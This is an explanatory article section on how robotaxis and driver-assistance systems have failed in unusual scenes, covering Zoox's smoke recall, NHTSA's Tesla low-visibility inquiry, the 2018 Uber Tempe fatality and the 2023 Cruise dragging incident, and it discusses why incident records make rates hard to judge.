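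Five of the six Phoenix events happened on a single day. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, but every car in a fleet runs the same software, so if one car mishandles a scene, the next to arrive probably will too. Shared software also makes repairs quick. Waymo stopped using freeways, changed the software and updated the whole driverless fleet in about two weeks.

### Smoke, glare and emergency scenes

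A robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon company, gives a clearer example of failed perception. On 20 June 2026, the empty car drove into a fire scene that was hidden in heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The car braked hard while steering away, stopped, and then backed out with guidance from a remote worker. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the fire in Las Vegas.

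In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox acknowledges that its software may not detect heavy smoke or respond to it. Smoke is difficult because the car must avoid it and it also degrades the sensors. A system built to see through light haze may filter out the signal that should make it stop. Remote help worked in this case, but only after the car had entered the scene, because a car can't request help with something its software hasn't detected.

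Zoox said this was the only such event in its records, but it recalled all 105 cars. It filed the report on 8 July, the day NHTSA sent a letter to every developer of driverless systems. The agency had documented several cases in which driverless cars drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. NHTSA (2026) wrote, "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'," and called the inability to deal with them a functional insufficiency.

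The letter gives no counts, but invented numbers can illustrate the point about rarity. If a car passed an emergency scene once in every 10,000 miles, one driver might meet a single scene in a year, while a fleet that covered 50 million miles would meet 5,000. Developers can therefore collect plenty of examples, and firefighters can stage more. But emergency scenes differ in the road they block, the vehicles present and what people are doing with their hands. Recognising a fire engine is a small part of the task, because the car also has to work out which way the crew wants it to go.

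NHTSA is also investigating whether Tesla's cars can detect when their cameras can't see well. Tesla's driving software, Full Self-Driving, is a driver-assistance system in these cars, so a person must supervise it. The cars rely on cameras, which can be blinded by sun glare, fog and dust. A runtime monitor in the software is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the inquiry began in 2024, after a Tesla running the software killed a pedestrian.

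In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which often comes before a recall. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The suspected defect is that the monitor doesn't detect the degraded view, so the driver gets no warning. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA also asks about warnings that leave drivers enough time to respond.

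Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't establish that failures are rare, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often the software was in use in glare or fog, or how often the monitor gave a correct warning. The investigation was still open in July and had not established a defect.

### Braking for harmless things

A developer could reduce missed hazards by making its cars stop for anything doubtful, but stopping in traffic can injure someone. In April 2024, two Zoox test cars with safety drivers braked unnecessarily hard within four days of each other, and a motorcycle ran into the back of each. In Las Vegas, the software braked for a cyclist beside the car while a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes approached quickly from behind, and the software wrongly predicted a collision. Zoox described both events in a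 chronology it filed with NHTSA.

Both collisions injured the motorcyclists, and Zoox later recalled the software in 258 vehicles, according to Claims Journal (2025). Zoox argued to the agency that neither problem was a defect, since such situations were unlikely and the resulting harm was small. In both cases the car detected a real road user but wrongly predicted what they would do next, so a more sensitive detector would not have prevented the errors.

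Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars. Frequent needless braking would probably raise that rate, so it doesn't seem to have made Waymo's cars more hazardous than human drivers to the traffic behind them. The figure can't rule out occasional harmful stops, and it doesn't cover Zoox, which hasn't published the necessary mileage.

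### Uber in Tempe, 2018

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the software. Uber's engineers had previously taken precautions against needless braking. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the software's calculations in its 2019 report.

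| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary, not in the car's path |
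| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 m away and travelling at 44 mph. The software kept changing how it classified her, and each time it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

A program needs at least two positions to calculate where something is going. If a person was 6 m from the car's lane a second ago and is now 4.6 m from it, they are approaching at 1.4 m/s and will reach the lane in a little over three seconds. After each change of category, the software used only the pedestrian's latest position, so it treated her as stationary. Once it had kept a category long enough to build up a new history, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, as a car or bicycle normally would.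 Its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross a road outside a crosswalk.

The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so and identified an emergency. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second while it checked the danger or the supervisor took over, because the company feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at about 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the software identified the emergency, it would have hit her at roughly 17 mph, ignoring the time that brakes take to build up force.

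The board named the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause, because she had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures. The company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, so the only backup was the supervisor, and people are bad at watching for rare events.

Perception, prediction and response all failed here. A person and a bicycle are both common on city streets, but the software had trouble with the combination. To avoid the collision, it only needed to keep track of a solid object moving steadily towards the car's lane, even if it couldn't classify that object correctly. A monitor could also have used the repeated changes of category as a warning sign, much as Seligmann and colleagues used disagreement between a robot's successive plans.

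Uber's delay was a crude way to set a threshold. It prevented some false alarms but slowed the response to every real emergency by a second. The software had already used more than four seconds before the delay began.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise's lawyers, published its findings in January 2024. In outline, they were these:

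1. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit the woman, who ended up beneath it.
2. The software had an inaccurate estimate of where she was, and it classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car.
3. After a side impact, the software was designed to move the car out of traffic, so after stopping briefly the car set off again.
4. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), at up to roughly 7 mph.
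5. One wheel began to turn at a different speed from the others. The software registered this as a fault and stopped the car for good.

Many drivers may well have been unable to avoid the first collision, since the woman landed in front of the car with almost no warning. But the dragging was avoidable, since Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

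The car's software detected the collision but mistook it for a different kind, and then correctly followed the rule for that kind. A camera on the left side recorded the woman's feet and lower legs until the car stopped, but after the impact the software did not classify or track them as part of a person. Object detectors train mostly on images of whole people at some distance, and a pair of legs beneath the car looks very different from those examples.

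Remote help could hardly have prevented the injury, because the car covered those 20 feet in a few seconds. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software to keep them stationary after similar collisions.

It is usually safer for a car to move out of traffic after a minor bump but to stay put after hitting a person. In the blackout, staying put blocked the ambulance. No single response is safe in every case, so the car has to identify the kind of anomaly, at least roughly, before it can choose one.

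### What the records leave out

Recalls and investigations record failures, while successes mostly go uncounted. No company publishes how many floods, fires and closed lanes its cars have encountered. Ten cars driving into emergency scenes would be alarming if the fleet had encountered 100 such scenes, but fairly reassuring if it had encountered 100,000. Waymo's figure of 7,000 dark traffic signals is a rare exception, which the company chose to release while answering criticism.

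Companies choose what else to release. Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stalled in the blackout, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. It disclosed the number three weeks later but kept its right to withhold such data in future. Cruise went further by leaving out of its first reports to NHTSA about the San Francisco collision that the car had dragged the woman. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. An engineer relying on those first reports would have classified the event as an unavoidable collision.

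The records can also be biased against robotaxis, because their failures are more likely to be documented than human drivers' mistakes. Robotaxis carry cameras, companies must report their crashes, and bystanders film stalled cars. A human driver who goes around a barrier into a flooded underpass and then reverses out leaves no record.

This is why there is no equivalent of the 68% for unusual events. Teoh and colleagues could compare Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers because states keep databases of police-reported crashes. Nobody counted how many human drivers blocked an intersection or ran through one during the blackout. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on its school-bus recall, but the recall report doesn't give the rates. Without matched figures for people, an incident can show that a robotaxi handled a scene badly,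 but not that it handles such scenes worse than people do.

IIHS wants a standard national system for reporting automated vehicles' crashes and miles. This would help assess everyday driving but would miss most of the stops in the blackout, since they involved no crash. For unusual events, companies would have to log every encounter of a given kind, such as each active fire scene, whether or not anything went wrong. The cars' cameras could also record how nearby human drivers handled the same scene at the same time.
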